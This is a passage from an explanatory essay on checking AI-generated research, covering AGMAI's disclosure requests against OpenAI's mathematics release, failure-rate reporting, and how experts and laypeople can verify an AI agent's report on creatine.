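Outsiders can't do some of these checks without material that only the developer has. The most detailed requests for it come from the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI), hosted by the Institute for Advanced Study. OpenAI had approached some of its members about forming an advisory board, but they set up an independent group instead. Its members are unpaid and have no power over what companies do.

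AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026) draws on more than 600 replies to a survey of mathematicians. OpenAI released its 722 manuscripts a week later and said in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that it had drawn on the group's advice. The table compares the main requests with what OpenAI did, including details reported by Constantin and by Leech and colleagues.

| AGMAI's request | OpenAI's release |
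|---|---|
| Prompts and summarised reasoning for each result | Provided for ten results |
| Time and cost for each result | An average of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing |
| How many comparable problems the model failed to solve | About 4,000 problems tried, 372 in the release |
| Formal proofs as far as possible | About 42% of main results |
| An archive that no AI company controls | OpenAI's own GitHub repository, with other options under discussion |
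| No testing of advanced problems on models outsiders can't use | An unreleased model produced the results |

The number of failures is one of the most useful things OpenAI disclosed. The 372 problems in the release are 9.3% of those tried, and OpenAI claimed to have fully solved 5.9%. Leech and colleagues contrast the 9.3% with a rate of 45% in an earlier OpenAI announcement. When the company released ten proofs in August, Willison (2026) noted that it hadn't said how many other problems it had spent money on without success. Without that number, readers couldn't tell whether the ten successes came from 12 attempts or 1,000.

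In *A Modest Proposal*, Woit (2026) wants mathematicians to follow experimental scientists and explain in detail how they used AI to get a result. A commenter replied that a computer-checked proof is already more reproducible than most mathematics, and that nobody expects people to make their inspiration reproducible. The commenter is right if the only question is whether the theorem is true, but Woit answered that mathematicians also need to know what these tools can do and how to use them.

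To verify the creatine report, the pharmacologist needs the agent's search terms, the pages it opened, the trials it excluded and why, and the script. She should also see the exact prompt, since a leading question can produce a one-sided report. Binkyte, Abuaddba and colleagues (*Inspectable AI for Science*, 2026) would add the model's version and settings, its outputs, and a record of what people changed afterwards. They accept that running the same model again may still give a different answer.

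Some records contain confidential material, such as patient data. In their demonstration, Binkyte and colleagues replaced the confidential parts with hashes, short codes that are computed from a file and change if anyone alters it. An auditor who later gets access to the file can use the hash to confirm that it is still the original. But a hash can't show that the record is complete. A company could run an agent five times, keep the most impressive report and publish an accurate log of that run alone. If outsiders can use the model, they can run the same question several times and see how much the conclusion varies.

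### A day, an hour or no training

A pharmacologist with a day can properly check the main conclusion of the creatine report. She should do her own search for trials before looking at the agent's list, so that the list doesn't influence what she looks for. She can then take the numbers from the papers, recompute the average and remove one trial at a time to see which ones matter. Suppose the eight trials count equally and show an average benefit of 0.20 on some scale. If two papers describe the same patients and each shows a benefit of 0.50, dropping one of them lowers the average to

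$$\frac{8 \times 0.20 - 0.50}{7} \approx 0.16.$$

If the report also left out a trial that found no effect and was large enough to carry as much weight as all the others combined, including it would halve the average again, to about 0.08. By evening she could defend her own conclusion, regardless of what the agent had written.

With only an hour, she should check whatever would most undermine the conclusion if it were wrong. For this report, that means looking for a recent systematic review and then reading who took part in the two largest trials. If she finds no reason to reject the conclusion, she can vouch only for the parts she checked, and she should say which ones. A mathematician with an hour and a Lean-checked theorem may be able to verify much more, because Lean's kernel checks the proof steps and she can spend the hour on the formal statement and its definitions.

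The teacher can't verify the report, but she can decide what she meant by the question. If she cares about remembering names and the trials tested recall of word lists, she can notice the mismatch without knowing any pharmacology. She can also reject a report whose links don't work or whose cited pages are about something else, though working links are little evidence that a report is accurate. She would learn more by reading the plain-language summary of a systematic review or by asking a pharmacist whether the main claim is right.

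In some cases, even the pharmacologist should withhold judgement. Suppose the report concludes that creatine slows early dementia, based on the agent's own analysis of data that nobody else can see. There is no earlier review, no record of what else the agent tried, and no check except another AI model reading the same report. An hour or a day of reading wouldn't help much, because the necessary evidence isn't available. The teacher shouldn't believe the conclusion or treat it as false, and she shouldn't change her treatment because of it. She can still ask her doctor whether anyone is running a trial.
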